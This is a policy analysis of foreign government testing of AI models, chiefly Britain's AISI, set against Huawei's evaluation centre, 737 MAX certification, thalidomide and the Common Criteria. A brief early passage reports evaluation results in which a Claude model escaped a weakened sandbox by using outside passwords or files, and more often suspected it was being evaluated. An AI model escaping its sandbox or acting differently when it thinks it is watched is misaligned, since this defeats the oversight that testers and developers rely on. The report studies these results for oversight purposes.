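| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes |
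| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Yes |

The two Claude products released in November share one underlying model, as their predecessors did, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). AISI and two other outside testers, METR and Frontier Design, tested that model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The release came 29 days after the Telegraph's report, so AISI must have got access soon after the reversal, if not before it.

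AISI's findings about this model do not seem to be public, but Anthropic's are. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which could be solved only by escaping it. The model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1, which AISI did not get, and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But compared with other recent Claude models, its output more often included the suspicion that it was being evaluated, which Anthropic admits makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. A second opinion from AISI on whether the improvement is real would therefore be valuable.

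AISI had good enough access to GPT-6.2 Astra for the Zero Energy tests. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded to the results by stressing that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the product on sale had stricter protections against dangerous cyber requests.

Burnham saw the findings before they were published on 1 December. In a speech the day before publication, he said it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control. It is proper for a prime minister to read a report by his own officials, and one purpose of AISI is to inform the government. But this case shows that British politicians can use AISI's results on an American model before the public or the model's customers have read them.

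The White House's request in September was informal, and its withdrawal apparently was too. No published agreement prevents the White House from making the same request about the next model, and the administration has not said whether it still expects to test new models before AISI does. It is also not known whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

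## Foreign testing in telecoms, aviation, medicines and IT security

AISI can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees and, as events in September 2026 showed, the White House does not interfere. Public bodies in older industries have checked foreign products for decades, and some have much stronger powers than AISI.

| Foreign check | Who paid | What the checkers could examine | What they could do |
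|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's network equipment in Britain | Huawei, except for a yearly audit | Source code, equipment, Huawei's engineers | Report flaws and advise operators; ministers gained a power to ban in 2021 |
| Boeing's 737 MAX in Europe | Boeing, through fees | At first mainly the American regulator's results; after two crashes, the design itself | Keep the aircraft out of service in Europe |
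| Thalidomide in the US | The applicant paid for the studies, taxpayers for the review | The company's application and published research | Refuse approval |
| IT products under the Common Criteria | The vendor | Documents and tests; source code at higher levels | Refuse a certificate |

### Huawei's equipment in Britain

The Chinese company Huawei became a supplier to BT, Britain's largest telephone company, in the mid-2000s. Officials did not tell ministers about the security question, which was a mistake, according to the *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report of Session 2013-14* (2013). Other British operators then began buying from Huawei too. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for weaknesses in its products.

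Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had assumed that Huawei paid for the centre and that the intelligence agency GCHQ ran it. In 2013 the committee discovered that Huawei also staffed it, The Independent reported. The committee called this a "self-policing arrangement" and wanted GCHQ employees to do the work.

Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, reviewed the centre later that year and left the staff on Huawei's payroll. His main reason, in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), was access. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made it harder to show their code to outsiders. As employees, the staff could see all the code and talk to the engineers who wrote it. Darroch accepted that this looked like a conflict of interest, and he added several protections:

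- GCHQ would lead the appointment of senior staff and chair the selection panel.
- An oversight board, with a senior GCHQ official in the chair and a Huawei executive as deputy, would check the centre's performance and independence.
- Auditors with security clearance would examine its independence from Huawei's headquarters every year.

The board began work in 2014, and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later took over as chair. The board tries to reach consensus, but the chair can make the final decision. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young carries out the audit and the government pays for it, but Huawei's executive on the board has to agree to the choice of auditor.

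The auditors found no serious interference, but they found small ways in which the centre depended on Huawei. In 2020 the company delivered six of nine hardware requests late, and at the end of the year it was slow to renew the letter that lets the centre's director manage money and staff. The board judged that neither problem had affected the work. It was more concerned about a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to test, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

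### What the Huawei centre found

In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the centre had done its part in assuring the government that any risks were sufficiently mitigated. Two years later the board's members, including those from Huawei, unanimously agreed a report that could offer only "limited assurance" and blamed "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering.

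The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes the centre's work in 2018, when about 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords, weak cryptography and errors that would let an attacker crash the equipment. Some serious flaws that the centre had already reported remained in newer versions.

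The centre also could not be confident that the source code it had read was the code running in British networks. The reason was Huawei's disorderly build process, the step that turns source code into the program that runs on a machine. An AI tester has a similar problem when a developer changes a model between the test and the release.

The government had set up the arrangement partly because it feared interference by the Chinese state. The NCSC did not believe that such interference had caused the defects. This is only limited reassurance about spying, since GCHQ had said from the start that nobody could be sure of finding everything in more than a million lines of code. The centre examined only Huawei's products, so its reports can't show whether equipment from Ericsson or Nokia, the main competitors, was any better.

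Most of the evidence suggests that Huawei did not capture the centre it paid for. Since 2012 the centre has sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time, so the company could not suppress unfavourable findings. In 2019 the centre withheld the full details of a vulnerability from Huawei until the British side had assessed the danger and protected itself, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). The centre's staff worked for Huawei, and few employees could withhold such information from their employer without strong outside backing.

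British testing got particular faults in Huawei's products fixed but was much less effective at changing how the company worked. After the centre found critical flaws in fixed-broadband equipment in 2019, the NCSC made Huawei rewrite the faulty code. By the end of 2020, Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre had reported and had provided eight product builds that the centre could match to their source code. But the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year. Huawei had promised in 2018 to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board never saw enough detail to have confidence in the plan.

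### Why Britain excluded Huawei

In January 2020 the NCSC still thought it could manage the risk, and it advised that operators could use a limited amount of Huawei equipment outside the most sensitive parts of their networks (NCSC, 2020).

The US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist, the Entity List, in May 2019 and tightened the rules a year later. From then on, suppliers anywhere in the world needed an American licence to provide Huawei with chips that Huawei had designed if American technology was used to design or make them. The NCSC expected that Huawei would have to either redesign its products around other companies' chips or develop chips without American tools, which would normally take decades. Either way, HCSEC would be examining unfamiliar equipment that Huawei had put together in a hurry, and the NCSC thought it might never gain enough confidence in the results.

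The sanctions also affected the testers. HCSEC belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was also on the Entity List, so Huawei apparently could not send it the restricted equipment and code. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company to get round this. That company was still active in 2024, according to Companies House's *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*.

On 14 July 2020 the UK government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year, and said they must remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027 (UK Government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*). The decision would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to three years, according to Johnston's *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost* (2020).

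Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment*, described the ban as giving in to pressure from the US and from many Conservative MPs. The NCSC's technical argument is coherent without that pressure, but it depends entirely on earlier US actions, which were partly intended to damage Huawei. The oversight board had no input into the decision. So the best-documented foreign testing programme in telecoms did not produce the ban, despite years of findings about bad engineering.

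The NCSC would have preferred to exclude new Huawei equipment from fibre broadband as well, but only Nokia could have replaced it at scale, and the NCSC judged that relying on one supplier was the greater risk. A tester in a country with few alternatives may have to accept a product it would otherwise reject.

For most of this period the British government had no specific legal power to exclude a supplier. It relied on advice, the operators' cooperation and Huawei's wish to protect its reputation. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 created such a power, and ministers used it in October 2022 to send binding directions to 35 operators, according to the UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).

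This check was valuable because HCSEC had access to the source code for years, and its staff of about 40 got to know Huawei's products well. AISI usually has a new model for only a short time before release and isn't known to see developers' code or training data. Huawei also had a commercial reason to give access, because it was selling to a handful of British operators who listened to the NCSC. AI developers lack that reason, since they can sell to millions of British customers without showing AISI anything.

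### The certification of the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. The arrangement saves public money and uses the engineers who know the aircraft best. But Boeing paid these people and controlled their careers. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, according to a later congressional investigation.

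The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by the end of 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. The FAA also agreed, at Boeing's request, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

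A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the fleet might have another 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. A faulty sensor set off MCAS in both crashes.

| Date in March 2019 | Authorities that stopped flights |
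|---|---|
| 11 March | China, then Indonesia |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain, the European Union, India |
| 13 March | Canada, then the United States |

On 12 March the FAA still said it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, phoned President Trump that day and assured him that the MAX was safe. Canada grounded the aircraft the next morning after seeing satellite data in which the two flights looked alike. The US did the same a few hours later, citing that data and evidence from the crash site.

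The foreign regulators who first grounded the 737 MAX had less information than the FAA, but they were readier to act on the fact that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months. They also had less to lose, since none of them had certified the MAX as its home regulator or had Boeing as a national champion. China was right to ground the aircraft, but its motives are harder to determine. It was in a trade dispute with the US and was developing a competing airliner, so caution also suited its industrial policy.

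### Europe's conditions for the aircraft's return

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had approved the MAX in 2017, relying largely on the FAA's work under an agreement between the US and the EU. During its review, EASA noticed that the pilots' electric trim switch could not fully balance the aircraft in some unusual conditions, but it accepted the design because pilots could also turn a wheel by hand. EASA had legal power and competent staff but still missed MCAS because it had mostly trusted the FAA's assessment.

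In April 2019 EASA gave the FAA four conditions for letting the MAX fly in Europe again:

- EASA would approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegating this to the FAA.
- It would complete its own, broader review of the aircraft's design.
- Investigators would have to understand the two accidents sufficiently well.
- Pilots would need adequate training.

EASA's own pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA lifted its ban on 18 November, and EASA followed ten weeks later, on 27 January 2021. The two agencies accepted nearly the same repairs, but EASA added a procedure that lets pilots silence a false stall warning, which had distracted the crews in both accidents. It also temporarily barred the aircraft from certain high-precision landings. Boeing agreed to develop an additional source of the sensor data whose errors had triggered MCAS.

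EASA's almost two years of work also led to improvements in American aircraft. In December 2022 the US Congress required Boeing's customers to fit every MAX with the two features the Europeans had requested, the extra data source and a way to switch off the false warning. The public also learned something from EASA's review that it could not have learned from a second FAA review, because the FAA would have been judging its own earlier decision.

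The FAA invited experts from nine foreign aviation authorities to join a panel, which reported in October 2019 that the agency had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020, and the FAA must now approve the people manufacturers appoint to do this work.

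EASA charges manufacturers for its reviews, so Boeing paid for the European review of the MAX. This did little harm to EASA's independence, because only EASA could readmit the MAX to Europe, where airlines had hundreds of the aircraft in service or on order. No foreign AI tester except the EU's AI Office has comparable power over a developer. Aviation regulators also have more time. An aircraft stays in production for decades and, unlike a frontier model, can still sell after a 22-month delay.

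### Thalidomide

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and other companies sold it in dozens of countries, often to pregnant women with morning sickness. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children. West Germany and Britain had no regulator that required proof of safety before a medicine went on sale.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found insufficient evidence on how the body absorbed the drug and on its long-term effects. Each time she told Merrell that its application was incomplete, the company had to submit more data and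 the 60 days started again.

In February 1961 Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking the drug. She asked Merrell, the company seeking approval, why it had not told her about this, and later demanded evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell contacted the FDA about 50 times to press for approval. The link with birth defects became public in November 1961, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

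Kelsey refused to treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, and the law let her put the burden of proof on the company. She had not discovered that thalidomide harms unborn children.

Merrell also applied in Canada, where the regulator allowed the drug in November 1960. It stayed on sale there until March 1962, about three months after its withdrawal in West Germany and Britain. Both regulators had the power to refuse the drug, and the difference seems to have come from the reviewer's expertise and stubbornness. It is slightly worrying for a safety system to depend on those qualities.

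The American protection was also incomplete, because the law allowed drug trials without approval. Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over a thousand doctors as part of a supposed trial, and the FDA later counted 17 affected births in the US. In October 1962 Congress closed most of this gap. It required companies to prove that a drug worked, ended approval by default, and required patients' consent in trials. Britain set up a committee on drug safety in 1963, and the European Economic Community adopted its first common rules on medicines in 1965.

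### When one medicines regulator relies on another

Repeating another regulator's drug review is slow and expensive, and small countries don't have the staff to review every drug. Many regulators therefore practise reliance, which the World Health Organization describes as giving significant weight to another regulator's assessment while remaining responsible for one's own decision. The US and the EU, for example, accept most of each other's factory inspections but decide separately whether to approve a drug.

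Britain goes further. Since January 2024 its medicines regulator, the MHRA, has had a fast procedure for drugs already approved by one of seven trusted regulators, including those of the US, the EU and Japan. In the simplest cases it aims to decide within 60 days. The MHRA can still refuse, but the company pays a fee and chooses which foreign approval to present, so it can pick the most favourable one.

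One regulator's error can spread to every country that relies on it. The Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm shows why separate reviews matter. In November 2020, none of the FDA's outside advisers voted to accept the one favourable main trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, but the FDA approved it in June 2021 because it reduced a protein in the brain that might be linked to the disease. That December, the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusal after reviewing the same main trials. A congressional investigation later found irregularities in how closely the FDA had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen. The European decision doesn't prove that the FDA was captured, since experts disagreed about the protein. But a regulator that relied on the FDA would have approved the drug without examining the evidence about the protein itself.

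Medicines regulators can rely on one another because each has the full trial data and usually publishes its reasoning. AI testing bodies publish much less. A drug also stays the same after its trials, whereas a developer can update a model every few weeks.

### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. Around thirty countries have agreed to recognise certificates that the others issue. A vendor can therefore have a product evaluated once, in one country, and sell it to several governments.

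The vendor writes a document listing the product's security functions and the threats it should resist. The vendor then chooses and pays a private laboratory to examine the product against that document. A national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Evaluations have seven levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, and higher levels require deeper examination. At EAL2 the laboratory mostly reviews design documents and runs tests, while at EAL4 it also examines some of the source code.

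A product with a high assurance level can still be insecure. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 but still needed urgent security updates afterwards, because the evaluation covered only the functions, threats and settings listed in Microsoft's own document.

Vendors pay the laboratories that test their products, which gives them the same influence over the laboratories that Gujarat's factories once had over their auditors. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that vendors shop around for the most lenient laboratory. Foreign testing does not protect against this, because vendors can also choose the country. An American company that finds one country's scheme too strict can go to another's.

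In 2008 Anderson and his colleagues Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch showed that criminals could tap two card-payment terminals common in British shops with very simple tools. The banks' trade body had reassured people by describing such terminals as evaluated under the Common Criteria, a respected international standard. But GCHQ, which ran the British scheme, had never certified them, and the evaluation reports were secret, so outsiders could not check the work.

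Until 2014, the members of the arrangement recognised one another's certificates up to EAL4. Since revising the arrangement that year, they have generally recognised them only up to EAL2, unless the evaluation follows detailed requirements that several countries have written together for that type of product. A country may also decline to recognise a certificate on national security grounds. By making this change, the members acknowledged that laboratories in different countries did not carry out deeper evaluations in a comparable way. The AI institutes had the same difficulty in their joint exercises, with much simpler tests.

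European countries have kept a closer arrangement for smart cards, under which they recognise each other's certificates at higher levels, but it has had failures too. In 2017 researchers led by a Czech university, whom no vendor had hired, found that a software library on chips from the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys. The chips had certificates at EAL5 or above. Estonia had to suspend and update about 750,000 identity cards. Several governments and companies had relied on the same evaluation, so they all missed the flaw.

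Huawei also used the Common Criteria. In 2020 it announced that its 5G base station had received an EAL4+ certificate from Spain. That year, Britain's NCSC could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because a Common Criteria laboratory checks whether a product meets the vendor's stated claims, while HCSEC could look for anything that might endanger a British network.

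## Whether foreign testing reduces favouritism and capture

### The argument for a foreign tester

A foreign tester gets its money and instructions from a government that the developer's home politicians don't control. When Britain's AISI tests an American model, it has no national champion to protect. The developer also employs fewer voters and has fewer friendly legislators in Britain than at home. AISI should therefore find it easier than CAISI to criticise a company the White House likes, or to report that a model is safe when the White House dislikes its developer.

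Foreign testing can help even if the foreign tester is biased, as long as its bias has a different source. Suppose a home tester wants to help a developer for political reasons, while a foreign tester wants to hurt it for commercial ones. If both report that the model is dangerous, the home tester's bias can't explain its finding, and the same is true of the foreign tester if both report that the model is safe. If they disagree, outsiders at least know that the results need a closer look.

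The best evidence for the argument is what the two bodies have published. The Trump administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, but it could not give AISI the same order. AISI published findings about OpenAI's newest models in September and December, including the only findings on GPT-6.2 Astra that any public body has published.

Several people have made parts of this argument. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presented AISI's researchers as free of the conflicts of interest they would have at a company, which supports government testing in any country. In Homeland Security News Wire, Juan Londoño wrote that an evaluation should give the public "a second voice" on a developer's safety claims. He thought the secret American review did not do this and wanted Congress to fix it, but a foreign tester that publishes its findings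 could also provide one. The British government goes further by presenting itself as an "honest broker" between countries.

### Politics in two countries

AISI is largely outside American domestic politics, but its own government also has an interest in what it finds. In late November 2026, after a cyber-attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AISI for a letter describing its gravest concerns. He wanted the letter to coincide with his appearance before a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of an analysis by Politico. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* confirms that he asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon.

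Burnham told the committee that AISI believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). Some officials thought he simply needed news for the hearing, which his allies denied. AISI may well be right, but a prime minister who makes the dangers of AI the main theme of his diplomacy benefits from alarming findings, just as a president who promises only to encourage the technology benefits from reassuring ones. Developers could reasonably ask whether AISI would publish a reassuring result as quickly as an alarming one.

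A tester with an alarmist government is a useful check on one with a complacent government, because it can help catch dangerous models. But pressure to sound alarmed could also lead it to treat a safe model as dangerous, which is a problem for the model's developer.

### Rivalry and the wish for investment

A government with its own AI industry has a reason to be hard on foreign models. The US government used CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models to promote American AI, which shows that accurate results can serve trade policy. A government without such an industry has less reason to be harsh, but it may want investment from foreign developers, which would give it a reason to be lenient.

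Britain is mostly in the second position. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes the country as having no major AI developer of its own. But Google DeepMind began as a British company and still has a large London operation, so a bad result for Google's Gemini might be more awkward for British ministers than one for OpenAI's GPT.

In April 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for AISI, which tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that month. DSIT officials were also drawing up proposals to attract Anthropic, ranging from a bigger London office to a listing on the London stock exchange alongside one in the US. A person familiar with the plans called a dual listing "the dream". City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that the effort intensified after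 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that the prime minister's office supported the effort.

AISI published striking cyber results for Mythos Preview, but these don't show whether AISI resisted any pressure, because a high score can also help a company sell its model.

DSIT had already signed memoranda with three developers whose models AISI tests: the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025).

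| Developer | Date in 2025 | What the government hoped to gain | What the memorandum offers AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February | Better online public services, support for start-ups, a secure supply chain for AI | Continued joint research on capabilities and security risks |
| OpenAI | July | Economic growth, AI in public services, new computing infrastructure | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information |
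| Google DeepMind | December | Gemini for government departments, automated laboratories, early access for scientists | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |

None of the three memoranda is legally binding. Each states that it does not affect future government purchasing, and Google DeepMind's adds that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in any competition for a contract. Google DeepMind's also rules out activities that could create a conflict of interest over such purchases. None of the three has a similar clause for testing. It would be easy to add one stating that AISI's findings and the commercial cooperation will not affect each other. This would not remove the temptation to soften findings, but AISI's staff could point to the clause if a minister asked for milder wording.

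The government is also a customer of AI companies. Anthropic announced that DSIT had chosen it to help build and pilot an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK, starting with advice for people looking for work. Civil servants have used OpenAI's GPT-4o in a tool that sorts replies to public consultations (DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*). Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* argued that regulators who depend on a company's tools may be more inclined to favour it. The same article pointed out that the memorandum doesn't tie the government to OpenAI. The risk is therefore moderate as long as other suppliers offer similar tools.

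British companies have a stake in the developers too. In October 2026 the British infrastructure firm Nscale was in talks with Anthropic over a $45 billion computing deal, according to *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* (Koopman, 2026). If the deal goes ahead, a delay to an Anthropic model could also hurt Nscale, which could then lobby British ministers.

AISI's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 separated it from the department that had been seeking Anthropic's investment. This probably reduces the risk of favouritism a little, but the Cabinet Office works closely with the prime minister, whose office had supported seeking the investment.

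Other possible foreign testers have similar interests, and may already be seeking investment from the companies they would test. Australia, for example, signed a memorandum with Anthropic in April that was aimed at economic opportunities as well as safety (Australian Government, 2026). In May it agreed to share testing practice with AISI while it was still setting up its own safety institute (Australian Government, *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security*, 2026).

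### Staff and money

Developers hire in many countries, so staff at a foreign testing body may hope for the same jobs as staff at a domestic one. An AISI researcher, for example, can join Anthropic or OpenAI without leaving London. City AM reported that Anthropic had about 200 employees in Britain and that OpenAI planned to make London its largest research hub outside the US.

Former British officials have also taken jobs at Anthropic. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Matt Clifford, once the prime minister's AI adviser, now leads the company's international affairs. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when Britain founded the institute, became a senior adviser to the company in 2025. A British tester may therefore have personal ties to an American developer, though neither appointment shows that anyone altered a test.

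AISI's funding is less of a worry because it doesn't depend on the US Congress or on developers' fees. In October 2026 the UK government promised AISI an extra £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

The same announcement also tied the government to developers in another way. The government will put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits, computing power, access and technical help (The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*). The lab will be a separate non-profit organisation, so this help doesn't pay for AISI's tests. The credits also probably cost the companies less than their stated value. But if either company withdrew because of an AISI report, ministers would lose a large contributor to a project they had just announced.

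### Access that another government can stop

Home and foreign testers can both lose access to the next model if they annoy its developer. A foreign tester can also lose access if the developer's home government objects. Britain faced this risk in June 2026, when US Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models. Koopman (2026) reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* that White House officials had signalled there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain.

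In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI. Kelly reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told Parliament that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to any organisation outside the US. This makes it less likely that Anthropic was punishing AISI for an earlier report, because no other foreign tester received the model either. It also means no foreign tester could give a second opinion on Mythos 5.1 before its release.

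The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Soon afterwards, Narayan said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked how secure this access was, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

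Ministers' lobbying helped AISI regain its access, but also made that access part of Britain's wider relationship with the US. Darren Jones, a former British cabinet minister, said that special access to American models was one reason the government would want to stay aligned with Washington (LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Setting up a body to test American models independently could therefore make a government less independent of the US.

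British policy has sometimes fitted this pattern. In September more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Australia, backed an initiative led by Norway and Finland for binding safety measures, but Britain did not sign. mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026) cites a person familiar with the government's thinking, who said the government worried that formal agreements at that stage could alienate the White House. The source did not mention AISI's access, and other considerations may have mattered too.

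Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes British expectations that closeness to Washington would guarantee access to frontier technology and influence for Britain's AI institutions. The technology deal from President Trump's state visit was reportedly on hold by July. It included plans to deepen AISI's partnership with CAISI and to promote American and British AI exports (The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*). A trade dispute can harm a technical partnership that is part of a trade agreement.

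AISI kept publishing findings about American models during the September dispute, and there is no evidence that it has softened one to please the US government. The risk of softening is greater if a future finding would embarrass that government itself, for example by showing that an American agency had missed a serious danger.

The EU's AI Office is harder to exclude, because it can demand access by law and developers want to sell in Europe. But the US government could threaten trade measures in response, and the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade for the EU. The Commission would then have to weigh one model's safety against the interests of European exporters.

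### What foreign testers don't know

A foreign tester doesn't necessarily get better information than a home tester. Like a home tester, it often relies on the developer for a description of the model, test results and tools. It may also get the model later or for less time. EASA, the European aviation regulator, missed the flaw in the 737 MAX because it had largely relied on the American regulator's work.

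Foreign testers sometimes know things that a home tester does not, such as other languages or the common weaknesses of their own country's networks. A foreign tester would therefore be most useful if it chose some of its own tests and used the developer's results only as a starting point.

### Britain's offer to be an honest broker

The idea of Britain as an honest broker is older than Burnham's government. In 2023, experts saw Sunak as trying to play that role between the stricter European approach to AI and the looser American one (TIME's *Rishi Sunak Wants the U.K. to Be a Key Player*). Burnham's version includes China and emerging powers such as India and Brazil. In his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, he said Britain could bring these countries together and agree a single set of global principles and standards.

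He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 for this. The aim is a "Manchester compact" at the leaders' summit that November, built on four principles:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and dangerous people can't get hold of it.

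The third principle is the closest to foreign testing. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that can't afford a large institute. Those countries would gain a check on the developer and its home government, but they would be relying on British judgement without their own check on AISI.

The jobs of broker and tester partly conflict, because a broker has to stay on good terms with every side and a tester may have to publish something that one side hates. Burnham said in his UN speech that Britain was "America's closest ally" and that AISI worked "hand in glove" with the US and the leading developers (Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*). This closeness may give AISI better access to American models, but a Chinese developer would have reason to doubt AISI's neutrality.

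Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that the US rejected any attempt at global control of AI. China didn't endorse the Norwegian and Finnish initiative either, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Politico's sources expected Britain to begin with technical standards that companies could largely police themselves, because a formal global agreement would probably meet American or Chinese resistance. Such standards would make tests easier to compare but would not give foreign bodies the right to run them.

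The American rejection of global rules doesn't rule out all foreign testing. Within weeks of Trump's speech, his administration again allowed AISI to receive new American models. It seems willing to permit foreign tests that it can stop, while opposing rules that would bind it.

British officials have told developers that they expect full visibility of new models and have threatened legislation if they don't get it. A British law could stop a developer from choosing to withhold a model from AISI. It would help less if the US government forbade the developer to share the model, because the developer would then have to break one country's law or leave the British market.

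### An illustration with two testers

A calculation with invented numbers can show how much a second tester might help. The real error rates of AISI and CAISI are unknown.

Suppose each of two testers has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, requiring clearance from both would reduce the chance that the model is cleared to 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

Two testers who use the same methods are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the testers always make them together. The probability that both wrongly clear the model is then:

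*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the probability that both testers miss the danger if their errors are independent, and the second is the extra risk from shared mistakes. With *r* = 0.5, the total is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12. If the first tester misses the danger, the second then misses it 60 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent.

If clearance from either tester is enough, adding a second tester makes it more likely that a model is wrongly cleared. The probability that at least one tester makes a mistake is 2*p* minus the probability that both do. That is 0.36 if their errors are independent and 0.28 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, compared with 0.2 for one tester alone.

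Stricter rules also hold back more safe models. Suppose each tester wrongly objects to a safe model with probability 0.1, and these errors have the same correlation. The table shows the average results for 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 are safe.

| Rule | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| One tester decides | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Both must clear, independent errors | 0.4 | 17.1 |
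| Both must clear, correlation 0.5 | 1.2 | 13.1 |
| Either can clear, independent errors | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Either can clear, correlation 0.5 | 2.8 | 5.0 |

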